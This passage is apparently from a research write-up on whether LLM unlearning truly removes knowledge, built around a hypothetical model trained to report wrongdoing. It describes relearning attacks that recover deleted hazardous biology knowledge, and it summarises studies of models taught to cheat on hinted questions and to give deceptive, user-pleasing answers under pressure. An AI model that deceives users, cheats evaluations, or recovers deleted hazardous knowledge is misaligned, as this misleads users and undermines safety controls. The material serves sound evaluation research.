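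Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell whether retraining recovers deleted knowledge or teaches it anew. An attacker who has some of the facts that a deletion was supposed to remove trains the unlearned model on them, then tests it on other deleted facts of the same kind that nobody could guess from the first group. For example, learning one stranger's birthday reveals nothing about another's. If a model trained on some people's birthdays then gives other people's correctly far more often than guessing would, it must have kept those birthdays after the deletion. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), which proposes another deletion method, uses the same design.

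For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its level before the deletion. On four-option questions, this figure includes some correct guesses. If accuracy was 80% before the deletion, for example, it would have returned to about 70%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have recovered about 83% of its accuracy above chance.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

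In Deeb and Roger's corrected findings, however, the same attack did not recover facts that they had added by fine-tuning. They warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how well a deletion method works on knowledge from pretraining.

This contrast is encouraging for the dam test. The model learned about Calder in fine-tuning, so deleting the event may be more realistic than deleting what a model knows about cybersecurity. Fine-tuning makes a small, recent change to the parameters, which further training may be able to undo. If the event were real and the model had already read about it in pretraining, the 88% result would be more relevant.

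But the relearning test may also be worse at detecting knowledge from fine-tuning. Training on some deleted facts can bring back others only if it reverses something that was blocking them all. Perhaps the facts learned in fine-tuning remained in the model, but training on some of them didn't unblock the rest. The decoder results give some reason for caution, since both the TOFU facts and the news articles entered the models through fine-tuning, but they can't settle the matter without a never-exposed comparison.

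The experimenter can check the test on a copy of the dam model that has been briefly trained to refuse questions about the dam, since the knowledge is almost certainly still present in that copy. If training the copy on half of the facts brings back the other half, the test can detect at least a shallow suppression of fine-tuned knowledge. Failing to recover anything after the real deletion is then stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone. If the test recovers nothing from the copy, the same result after the real deletion is very weak evidence.

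To run the test, the developer needs to include many arbitrary details in the accounts from the start. Suppose there are 200, such as memo numbers, room numbers and the birthdays of minor witnesses, and the model gives 2% of them correctly after the deletion. The experimenter trains a copy of the model on 100 of the details and tests it on the other 100. If the copy's accuracy on those rises to 38%, while a model that never saw the accounts reaches 3% after the same training, much of the knowledge survived the deletion. The experimenter must then discard the copy and measure the reporting rate on the model it was copied from, which has not relearned anything.

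Memo numbers are easy to test but unlikely to make a model report a clinic. The outline of the story matters more and may remain after the numbers are gone, but it is also much easier to guess.

One solution is for the developer to decide minor plot details by tossing a coin, such as whether Calder posts the readings or delivers them by hand. A model never exposed to the story would get about half of these right. If 40 such facts were left out of the relearning, that model would score 30 or more by luck only about once in 900 tests. But these details are only a sample of the plot, and the central fact that Calder reported her firm can't be decided by a coin toss.

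A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* notes that simple memorised facts may use different circuits from learned skills, and so may respond differently to unlearning. If this also applies to dispositions, it would help the dam test, because a deletion could remove the facts and leave the readiness to report. It would also mean that how easily the facts return is weak evidence of how easily the behaviour would.

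### Relearning from related text

Deleted knowledge can also return after further training on text that doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related public text. Training on general encyclopedia-style information about the Harry Potter series led a model to reproduce memorised passages from the books word for word. Training on public medical articles led a model to give hazardous biological information that the deletion was meant to remove.

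The Harry Potter result is the clearer evidence of recovery, because an encyclopedia article can teach a model who the characters are, but not long passages from the novels. With the medical articles, it is harder to rule out that the model learned something new and combined it with other knowledge.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on related text restores deleted knowledge more because of similar sentence structure than because of a shared subject. Text with the same structure as the forgotten material consistently brought the knowledge back, even when the subject was different. The paper's explanation is that such text produces similar activations and pushes the parameters in similar directions. Rewriting the forget questions in many different structures before the deletion made the knowledge much less likely to return.

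This gives the dam experimenter a relearning test that adds no information about the event. If the deletion used questions such as "Who received the true readings?", the experimenter can train a copy on questions of the same form about unrelated subjects, such as "Who received the winning ticket?" If the copy then answers questions about Calder that a never-exposed model with the same training can't, the knowledge must have survived the deletion. This counts as recovery even if the copy has only stopped refusing.

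The finding also means that any fine-tuning between the deletion and the clinic scenarios could bring back event knowledge, even if it only teaches the model to answer in a convenient format. The experimenter should either finish all such training before the deletion or repeat the knowledge probes after the training.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores the model's original behaviour, and irreversible if it doesn't. It also calls forgetting catastrophic if the model's other abilities collapse. The best result for the dam test would be forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Across six deletion methods and two models, the paper found this exceptionally hard to achieve.

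The paper compares the activations of the models before deletion, after deletion and after relearning. One of its measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its usual linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X and Y contains two models' activations for the same text, after subtracting the average of each column. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if they have little in common.

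Other measures track how far the activations shift along their main directions of variation and use Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter. In the reversible cases, the model's outputs could collapse while its internal features remained largely intact, but in the irreversible cases the damage to these features went deeper. The paper's theoretical explanation is that small changes to parameters near the output can make a model appear to have forgotten much more than it has. This fits the suppression near the output that Shone and Dunlap describe for NPO and gradient ascent.

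These measures are better at detecting large changes than at detecting the loss of one story. A precise deletion of the dam event should hardly alter the activations on most texts, so a CKA near 1 could mean either that the deletion was precise or that it did almost nothing. A low value is also hard to interpret, because a badly damaged model might be slow to relearn anything, whether or not it has kept the event knowledge. To check for such damage, the experimenter can also train the model on a new invented event and compare how quickly it and the never-exposed model learn it.

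A more informative test compares the deleted model with the never-exposed one, separately on questions about Calder and on the clinic scenarios. On the Calder questions, deletion should have moved the dam model's activations towards those of the never-exposed model. On the clinic scenarios, the two models' activations may still differ even if the deletion was perfect, because a model that has acquired a readiness to report would presumably process the false bills differently.

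## Judging removal when the probes disagree

After the deletion, the dam model might fail every question about Ruth Calder while a decoder still produces memo numbers from its activations. Either the questions missed knowledge that the model still has, or the decoder's result is a false positive. False positives are easy to produce, because a test can supply the information it then detects.

### Tests that supply the answer

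Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's fictional authors existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly. In an unlearned model this would have looked like recovered knowledge, but Phi-1.5 had never known anything about these authors. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to patterns in TOFU that let a model guess some answers from others. If some of an author's ten questions were used for fine-tuning and others were held back, facts learned about that author may also have helped.

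A prompt can supply information too. Some researchers search for a string of tokens that draws out deleted knowledge when they place it before a question. In one earlier experiment, a string of 100 tokens brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on just under 1,300 questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues compared how much information the string could hold with how much the correct answers would need:

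string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Each token in the string is one of about 32,000, and each question has only four options, so the string had room to encode the answers. This doesn't show that it did. The researchers used fewer than ten questions in their search, so the string can't have stored the answers to the others one by one. But it could have pushed the model towards a general trick, such as choosing the longest option.

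In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the biology questions until it had memorised them. They used this copy and seven of the questions to find a string, then gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over information from the copy, or it may have helped the original use what it already knew. Nothing had been deleted from the original, so the gain could not be recovery of deleted knowledge. If a string produces a similar gain in the deleted dam model, the experimenter should try the same string on the never-exposed model before calling the gain recovery.

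Sometimes a model regains more knowledge than the retraining used to test it could have taught. Feng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a model scored 64.4% on the biology questions before deletion with RMU, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. Five texts from outside the forget set can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the deletion.

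Feng and colleagues propose two principles, the first of which is minimal information injection: a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They recommend that researchers set and disclose an "injection budget", though they admit that counting bits is a crude way to measure it. Counting bits works fairly well for arbitrary details. A random six-digit memo number takes about 20 bits, so a 100-token string could supply at most 75 of them. If a string of that length brought back 150 memo numbers, at least half must have come from the model.

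### Correct letters without knowledge behind them

Feng and colleagues' second principle, downstream task awareness, is that tests should cover the ways people will use the model. With one optimised string in the prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. Results after retraining also depended on the scoring method, especially after NPO. Accuracy returned to the original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared those of the full answers.

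They also tried a memorisation test, which searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce the correct answer. When the model had to rank the right letter above the other three, RMU and NPO both appeared to have removed a little knowledge. When that letter had to be the most probable of all tokens, they appeared to have removed a lot. When the model had to write the answer, RMU still appeared to have removed some, but the NPO model produced the answers more readily than the original. For the dam test, the written answers matter most.

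Another experiment on hazardous biology tested whether models could explain their correct multiple-choice answers. A researcher calculated the average difference between an original model's activations and those of unlearned versions, then removed that direction from the unlearned versions' activations. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9% after RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% after a variant of it, compared with 73.2% for the original. The researcher then had the models explain the answers that had changed. Only 40% of the explanations after RMU, and 47% after the variant, supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen letter, made no sense or gave it no support.

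These percentages probably understate how real the recovery was. Only 63% and 60% of the explanations were coherent even for questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after the change, so much of the incoherence came from damage the deletion had already done. The samples were also small. The clearer false alarm came from a model treated with gradient difference. Training it on school mathematics raised its biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but also raised its general knowledge score from 24.9% to 54.7%. The training had apparently repaired a broken model, so the biology score alone is poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

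### Which part of the text the probe measures

Reading probabilities avoids the trouble with letters, but the result depends on which tokens the experimenter includes. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, taught a 7-billion-parameter model sentences that each contained a random 16-character code. They then fine-tuned it on unrelated material and used three probes to check whether its memory of the codes had changed. One averaged −log p over the first 20 tokens of each sentence, another averaged it over the code alone, and the third tested whether the model could still recite the sentence. In the table, a positive change means the text became less probable.

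| Case | Change over first 20 tokens | Change over the code | Sentences recited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised codes, then training on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% (100% before) |
| Memorised codes, then training on refusals | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% (100% before) |
| Partly learned codes, then training on screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% (0% before) |

In the first case, the 20-token probe missed a real loss because the damage was in the code's last token, which lies outside the first 20. In the second, it showed a change although the codes were intact, because about 99% of the change was in the standard wording before the code. In the third, the model appeared to remember the codes better, but only because their opening tokens had become more probable, and the model may have learned only what such codes look like.

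Fan and colleagues picked these cases after the fact from 34 conditions, and two smaller models did not reproduce all three patterns. The cases therefore show how a probe can mislead but don't establish how often this happens. For the dam model, the experimenter should score only the tokens that carry the fact, such as the six digits in "Calder's memo bore the number 482913".

Scores based on matching words can also overstate how much knowledge was removed. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes cases where the usual scores fell almost to zero although the model had only rephrased the sensitive information.

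### Replacing the reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. If a deleted fact no longer appears in the answers but still appears in the traces, the difference may look like a measure of hidden memory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this interpretation in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught a DeepSeek model facts about 60 invented authors, using traces that restated each author's biography, then applied NPO to the answers alone. When they supplied the first six tokens of a distinctive phrase about an author, the answer contained the whole phrase 60% of the time, down from 100%, while the trace contained it 83% of the time. The supposed leak was the gap of 23 percentage points between trace and answer.

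Li and colleagues then replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence about completing a fact, without changing the parameters. The answer rate fell from 60% to 37%, also 23 points. Since changing the text before the answer can have as large an effect as the supposed leak, the gap can't reliably measure what the parameters store. In a repeat with another random seed, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the trace raised the answer rate from 68% to 100%.

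On a second model, the result depended on how the scoring software treated replies that lacked the marker that ends the trace. At least 60% of the replies lacked it. When the software counted these entirely as answers, the gap was −92 points. Counting them entirely as traces would have made it +92.

The gap is a bad measure, but the traces are still good evidence that knowledge survived. One trace gave an author's exact date of birth and the prize that her first novel won. A never-exposed model could not have produced that date of birth, so it is stored knowledge even if it came from a template that the deletion never touched, as Li and colleagues suggest it may have. If the dam model's trace contains Calder's memo number, the deletion has failed, whatever the gap is.

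### Saturated and blind probes

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained eight very small models on one secret each, such as a number, name or date, then tried to erase it. Erasure succeeded in four models, where the probability of the secret fell below 2%. In the other four, the probability stayed between 14% and 99.9%. A classifier on the models' activations got the maximum score of 1.000 on all eight.

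Rupa and Andy describe the probe as "saturated by construction". Each model had only one secret, so the classifier only had to tell one string from others, which it could do from the tokens themselves. It would presumably score 1.000 even on a model that had never seen the secret, so its score can't show whether erasing the behaviour also removed the knowledge behind it.

To avoid this in larger models, Rupa and Andy trained the classifier on several memorised texts and tested it on another. They then subtracted the accuracy the same procedure achieved on two sets of texts the model had not memorised. This baseline reached roughly 0.8 in the middle layers of Mistral 7B, so an accuracy of 0.8 there would not have been evidence of memorisation. Even after the subtraction, a model with random parameters, which can't have memorised anything, averaged 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained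 version.

A very low accuracy can also mislead. After one deletion, the classifier had an accuracy of zero. Reversing its answers would make it perfect, so the information was still there. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy. This correction also raises the score that chance can produce. When the labels were shuffled on a small set of texts, the best corrected accuracy across five layers had a 95th percentile of 0.929.

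A probe may also be unable to detect the knowledge. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned a small model until it was almost certain to recite a new string. A classifier trained on texts that the model had memorised in pretraining scored 0.500 on this string at nearly every layer, the same as guessing. The dam model learned about Calder in fine-tuning, so the same classifier might have failed to detect that knowledge even before the deletion.

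### Calibrating the probes

Running each probe on models already known to have or lack the knowledge can expose both faults. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on material about some of TOFU's authors, in varied formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. For each probe they calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance. Word overlap with the correct answers had an AUC of 0.79, so it would rank about one pair in five wrongly. They then set each probe's threshold at the score that classified the most models correctly.

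A probe that separates models with the knowledge from models without it may become less reliable once the experimenter alters the model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures on models that process both images and text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was best at separating the two groups, but it did less well after relearning or quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely). If a probe involves retraining the dam model, the experimenter has to calibrate the probe on reference models retrained in the same way.

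For the dam test, a workable procedure is:

1. Before the deletion, write down every probe, how to score it, how to set its threshold, and how much general damage is acceptable.
2. Run every probe on several never-exposed models and on the dam model before deletion, with the same prompts and number of attempts.
3. Discard any probe that doesn't separate the two, and set the thresholds for the others.
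4. Run the remaining probes on the deleted model and check it for general damage.
5. Report every result beside its two reference values, including those of the discarded probes.

The relearning test needs a different upper reference, because the dam model before deletion has nothing to relearn. The copy trained to refuse questions about the dam can take its place. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

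| Probe | Never-exposed models | Knowledge present | After deletion | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 12% | 97% | 13% | No sign of knowledge |
| Completing a report | 20% | 95% | 22% | No sign of knowledge |
| Questions linking two facts | 9% | 11% | 10% | Discard: the probe is blind |
| Classifier on activations | 99% | 100% | 100% | Discard: the probe is saturated |
| Relearning, on facts left out of the training | 3% | 95% | 38% | Knowledge remains |

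The three usable probes put the deleted model about 1%, 3% and 38% of the way from the lower reference to the upper one. The average, 14%, isn't close to any of these scores and could be mistaken for a sign of nearly complete deletion. The deletion more likely suppressed the knowledge than removed it. Questions and completions can miss suppressed knowledge, so their low scores don't contradict the 38% from relearning.

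This gives a single positive result a lot of weight, so the experimenter has to allow for chance. If each of ten independent probes has a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A sensible precaution is to keep some facts in reserve and repeat any positive probe on them. The false alarm rate is also uncertain when there are few never-exposed models. Even if none of 30 such models exceeds a threshold, the true rate could be almost 10%.

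A model that fails to relearn the deleted knowledge also needs the damage check, including a test of whether it can still learn a new invented event. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the deleted subjects. Other versions appeared to resist the attack, but some had collapsed, and a measure of how far their internal structure had changed on general material helped to identify them.

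Disagreements can also show how a deletion works, which averaging the results can hide. In the experiment that removed directions from the activations, the researcher also took the model treated with the RMU variant and removed the direction that controls refusal. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero, but its biology score did not improve, whereas removing the other direction had raised that score by more than 20 points. A learned refusal was therefore probably not blocking the answers.

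### No leaks in 300 questions

Suppose every usable probe is negative, and the deleted model answers none of 300 questions about arbitrary details correctly. This doesn't show that it would fail every such question. If p is the share of all such questions that it would answer correctly, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

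p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The leak rate is therefore probably below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer.)

The calculation requires the questions to be independent. Suppose instead that they are 60 rewordings of each of five facts, and that a model which has kept a fact answers all 60 while one that has lost it answers none. The experimenter then has five observations, not 300:

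p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Even if the model had kept 45% of the facts, there would be about a one in twenty chance that five facts chosen at random were all ones it had lost.

Real questions usually fall somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of questions is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of questions, m the number about each fact, and ρ the correlation between answers about the same fact. With 300 questions, 60 per fact and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 43 and the bound about 7%. Such clustering does occur. In the first case that Fan and colleagues describe, the model failed 7 of 60 recitations, but all seven involved the same three codes out of 20. Li and colleagues likewise treated each author as one unit when they calculated their intervals.

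The best design has 300 separate facts with several wordings each, and scores each fact only once. The facts should also come from many different accounts, because details that the model learned together may disappear together.

The 1% is a bound on what the questions reveal, which may be less than what the model retains. The experimenter can estimate the difference using the copy trained to refuse, which still has nearly all the knowledge. If the questions bring out 20% of the facts in that copy and work equally well on the model with the knowledge deleted, the bound on retained facts is 1% divided by 0.2, or 5%. This calculation doesn't work for guessable questions.

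Both bounds apply only to the kind of knowledge the questions tested. The 300 questions about memo numbers, room numbers and birthdays sample the arbitrary details in the accounts, but not the plot, Calder's reasons, or associations that the model never puts into words, such as a suspicion of identical readings. The deletion may have affected these kinds of knowledge differently, so the leak rate for one can't be inferred from the rate for another. Asking 3,000 questions about memo numbers would lower the first bound to 0.1% but leave the experimenter just as uncertain about the plot. The experimenter can therefore claim that the model probably reveals less than 1% of the arbitrary details when asked, but not that 99% of its knowledge of the events is gone.

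## Measuring whether the behaviour survives

After deleting the event knowledge and checking that it is gone, the experimenter runs the scenarios again. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a behaviour through accounts of an event, deleted the event knowledge, checked the removal with several kinds of probe, and then retested the behaviour, whether on models of historical figures or on others. The closest candidate for a historical figure is the model that adopted a Hitler persona after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on 90 harmless details, but they deleted nothing from it.

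The existing evidence is partial. Researchers have deleted either the examples that taught a behaviour or the behaviour itself, then measured what was left.

### Deleting the examples that taught a behaviour

Much of this evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of questions, most of them unrelated to medicine. When a quarter of the bad examples were deleted before fine-tuning, the rate was 26.8%, and when half were deleted, it was 26.3%. Replacing the same examples with correct advice reduced the rate much more,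 to 19.5% and 14.1% respectively.

Epifano deleted the examples before training, so the model can't have retained anything from them. The behaviour survived because the remaining examples taught the same thing. Likewise, if the developer left out half of the accounts of the Vellan dam, the other half would still teach the model about it.

Deleting the examples from a model that has already learned from them can have very different results in different models. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher favours option E, and the models learned to give the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The researchers then applied gradient ascent to the cheating examples while continuing to train the models on questions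 without hints. The cheating rate in the table is the share of questions, out of those a model answers correctly without the hint, for which it switches to the hinted wrong answer when the hint is added.

| Model | Stage | Cheating rate | Correct answers with a hint | Correct answers without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 26.1% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| | Taught to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 45.5% |
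| | After gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 19.8% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
| | Taught to cheat | 71.9% | 9.7% | 46.8% |
| | After gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.7% | 39.5% |

In the larger model, about 42% of the rise in cheating survived the deletion. In the smaller one, cheating almost vanished, but so did correct answers to questions with a hint. The smaller model had largely lost the ability to answer any question that contained a hint, rather than become honest. Measuring only the cheating rate would have made the deletion look excellent.

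A model can also lose particular answers but keep the manner in which it gave them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B to be rude, collected its answers, and used NPO to make them less likely. A measure of how much of those answers the model could still reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. Its rudeness barely changed, moving only from 5.3 to 8.5 on a scale from 0 (as rude as possible) to 100 (not rude at all).

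This is the closest result to what the dam test would look for, but it has two weaknesses. First, the prompt still included the instruction to be rude, which a model can follow without remembering its earlier answers, whereas the dam model gets no instruction to report anyone. Second, the result depended on how long the deletion ran. In a longer comparison, NPO raised the score for rudeness to 49 and the score for sycophancy to 99.5, but barely changed a tendency to make things up. Li and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model can lose the wording without losing the behaviour, but not that the two are generally separate.

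### Skills that stopped at the training examples

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to delete skills instead of facts. They turned 21 standard tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and grammar, into questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the correct answers to one task, then trained it further on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. If the model had lost the skill, it would score 50% on new questions from that task.

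The model learned to give near-random answers to the questions used in the deletion. On new questions, the results varied enormously:

| Task | Accuracy on new questions after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 86% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 76% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 69% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 50% |

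No simple rule predicted which skills could be deleted. Deletion tended to work on language tasks but not on commonsense ones, though the model still scored 79% on MultiNLI, a language task that also tests whether one text implies another. A task's difficulty didn't predict the result. Skills were somewhat easier to delete if the model had been less confident in its answers, or if its activations varied less between questions. Training on reversed answers instead of random ones produced the same pattern.

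Even when the model had apparently lost a skill, a linear classifier trained on its activations could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as before the deletion. So the deletion had changed the model's behaviour without removing the information needed for the skill. The classifier also did about as well on the model before any fine-tuning, so most of this information came from pretraining. The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether facts learned in a recent fine-tuning would also survive deletion.

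So the dam model can forget only the examples used in the deletion. Even if it stops reporting in the dam-inspection scenarios included there, it may still report the clinic. The retest therefore has to use scenarios that were left out of the deletion.

### Deception removed, knowledge kept

A behaviour can disappear while the relevant knowledge stays. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that often misled users under pressure. The pressure was usually an instruction to keep the user happy by agreeing, followed by a question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly without this pressure and falsely with it.

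Their method, PACT, trains the model to give its own honest answer under pressure. In the training text, the model starts its reasoning by recognising the pressure and declining to yield to it. PACT also trains the model to keep following harmless instructions. On new questions, deceptive answers under pressure fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other. Without pressure, the models answered about as many questions correctly as before, and they now did equally well under pressure.

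Tang and Khanna then examined activations from a simpler version of the method, which leaves out the note about the pressure. They used a linear classifier to detect whether a prompt contained the pressure. Its accuracy was 0.99 before the model's training and between 0.93 and 0.99 afterwards, depending on the layer, although the model now behaved differently. The classifier would probably do well on almost any competent model, because the prompts with pressure contained an extra instruction, so its accuracy is not evidence of a hidden tendency to deceive. When Tang and Khanna tried to predict from the original models' activations which questions would make the models give in, they did little better than chance, so they could not tell whether some internal precursor of deception had survived.

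Retraining gives better evidence that the change was shallow. Ten training steps on deceptive answers raised the rate of apparently deceptive answers from 2.9% to between 59% and 75% in one PACT model, and from 6.8% to about 78% in the other. The same training made the original models deceive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had answered honestly. By contrast, 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions barely changed the models trained with the simpler version.

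Tang and Khanna thus removed the behaviour and kept the knowledge, which is the reverse of what the dam test is meant to do. Their result makes it more plausible that the two can be separated, but it doesn't imply that the knowledge can be removed without losing the behaviour. A model can lose its tendency to deceive and still know the truth, but it can't answer honestly without that knowledge. A model's tendency to report wrongdoing may or may not depend on its knowledge of Ruth Calder.

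### Why a control deletion is needed

Deleting the model's knowledge of the event requires more training, and any further training can change a behaviour that the model learned recently. Researchers at OpenAI report that a little more fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, even if the new data are unrelated to the original bad examples. If the dam model's reporting is as easy to reverse, deleting almost any knowledge could reduce it.

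In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues repaired a misaligned model by training it on optimistic questions and answers about AI. A reader raised a similar objection, suggesting that the new training had perhaps just made the model forget the old training, in which case general text about other subjects might have worked equally well. Epifano made a comparison that addresses this objection for a different repair, training one copy of a misaligned model on correct medical advice and another on the same amount of ordinary chat. The first copy's rate of misaligned answers ended up 12.5 points lower than the second's (95% interval 5.8 to 19.2), so the content of the new training mattered.

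A control deletion allows the same kind of comparison by removing, at the same strength, an unrelated event from a second copy of the dam model. If reporting falls equally in both copies, losing the knowledge of Calder probably didn't cause the drop.

The developer has to prepare the control before the first fine-tuning. The model needs to have learned the control event in the same way as the dam event, so the training data should include as many accounts of one as of the other. The control event could be a town moving its clock tower to a new square, and nobody in the accounts of it should discover or report any wrongdoing. The control forget set should match the dam forget set in the number of facts, the length of the answers and the kinds of question.

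"The same strength" can mean the same number of training steps or the same amount of forgetting. If the model forgets the clock tower in 100 steps but takes 300 to forget the dam, a control that stops at 100 steps will underestimate the damage done by 300. Running the control for 300 steps fixes this, but the later steps may do unusual damage because the model has already forgotten the clock tower. It is best to report the results of both controls.

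One control deletion may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues trained models to forget one task and then tested them on others. How much a skill suffered depended mainly on the skill itself rather than on which task the model was trained to forget. Many skills suffered more when the training targeted another task than when it targeted them. For example, models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess whether one text implied another. An unrelated deletion could therefore reduce the dam model's reporting at least as much as deleting the dam event.

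### The dam model in 400 scenarios

Suppose the experimenter runs each version of the model once on 400 scenarios. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Version of the model | Scenarios in which it reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 80 | 20% |
| Dam model, before deletion | 320 | 80% |
| Dam model, after event deletion | 248 | 62% |
| Dam model, after control deletion | 264 | 66% |

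Without the control, it would look as though the event knowledge had accounted for 18 points of the reporting rate. But deleting the clock tower reduced reporting by 14 points, and it had nothing to do with dams or regulators. The effect specific to the event is

62% − 66% = −4 points

With 400 scenarios for each model, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.034

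The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −11 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with no event-specific effect or with a loss of up to about 11 points. After the control deletion, the model's reporting rate is still 46 points above the original model's, and a loss of 11 points would be about a quarter of that rise. If the control is a fair match, at least about three-quarters of the remaining rise did not depend on what the event deletion removed.

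The interval can be narrower if both models face the same 400 scenarios, because the experimenter can then look only at the ones where they behave differently. Suppose that in 30 scenarios only the model without the dam knowledge reports, and in 46 only the control model does. The difference is still −4 points, but the interval runs from about −8 to 0. If each model faces a separate, unrelated set of scenarios, narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 2,000 scenarios per model.

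Testing more scenarios doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of control event. If five control deletions gave reporting rates of 58%, 63%, 66%, 69% and 74%, with an average of 66%, a rate of 62% after the event deletion would look ordinary. If all five gave between 65% and 67%, it would look more like a small but real effect. The experimenter should also repeat the event deletion with different random seeds, since a single run may be unusually destructive or mild.

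The 20% baseline also needs a control, because further training could make the original model more or less inclined to report, even though it never read about Calder. Applying the clock tower deletion to a version of the original model that learned only about the clock tower would show whether it does. If that version reports in 30% of scenarios after the deletion, the rise that remains after the control deletion is 36 points rather than 46.

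### How much survival should change our minds

Suppose the experimenter decided in advance what counts as survival, for example that at least half of the rise remains after accounting for the control deletion, and the dam model passes. How much more confident should we be that it has a disposition?

The answer depends on how likely it is that the deletion removed all the event knowledge. Let D mean that the model has a disposition, let S mean that the behaviour survives, and let c be the probability that the removal was complete. If the model has no disposition, assume that its reporting came only from recall. Then take these illustrative figures:

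- Before the test, a disposition and mere recall are equally likely.
- If there is a disposition, the behaviour has a 90% chance of surviving.
- If there was only recall and some of it remains, the chance is also 90%.
- If there was only recall and it has gone, the chance is 10%.

Without a disposition, the probability of survival is

P(S | no D) = 0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c

and because the prior odds are even, Bayes' theorem gives

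P(D | S) = 0.9 / (0.9 + P(S | no D))

If complete removal is 50% likely, P(S | no D) is 0.5, and the probability of a disposition is 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%. If complete removal is 95% likely, P(S | no D) falls to 0.14, and the probability of a disposition rises to 0.9 / 1.04, or 87%.

| Probability that removal was complete | Probability of a disposition if the behaviour survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
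| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% |

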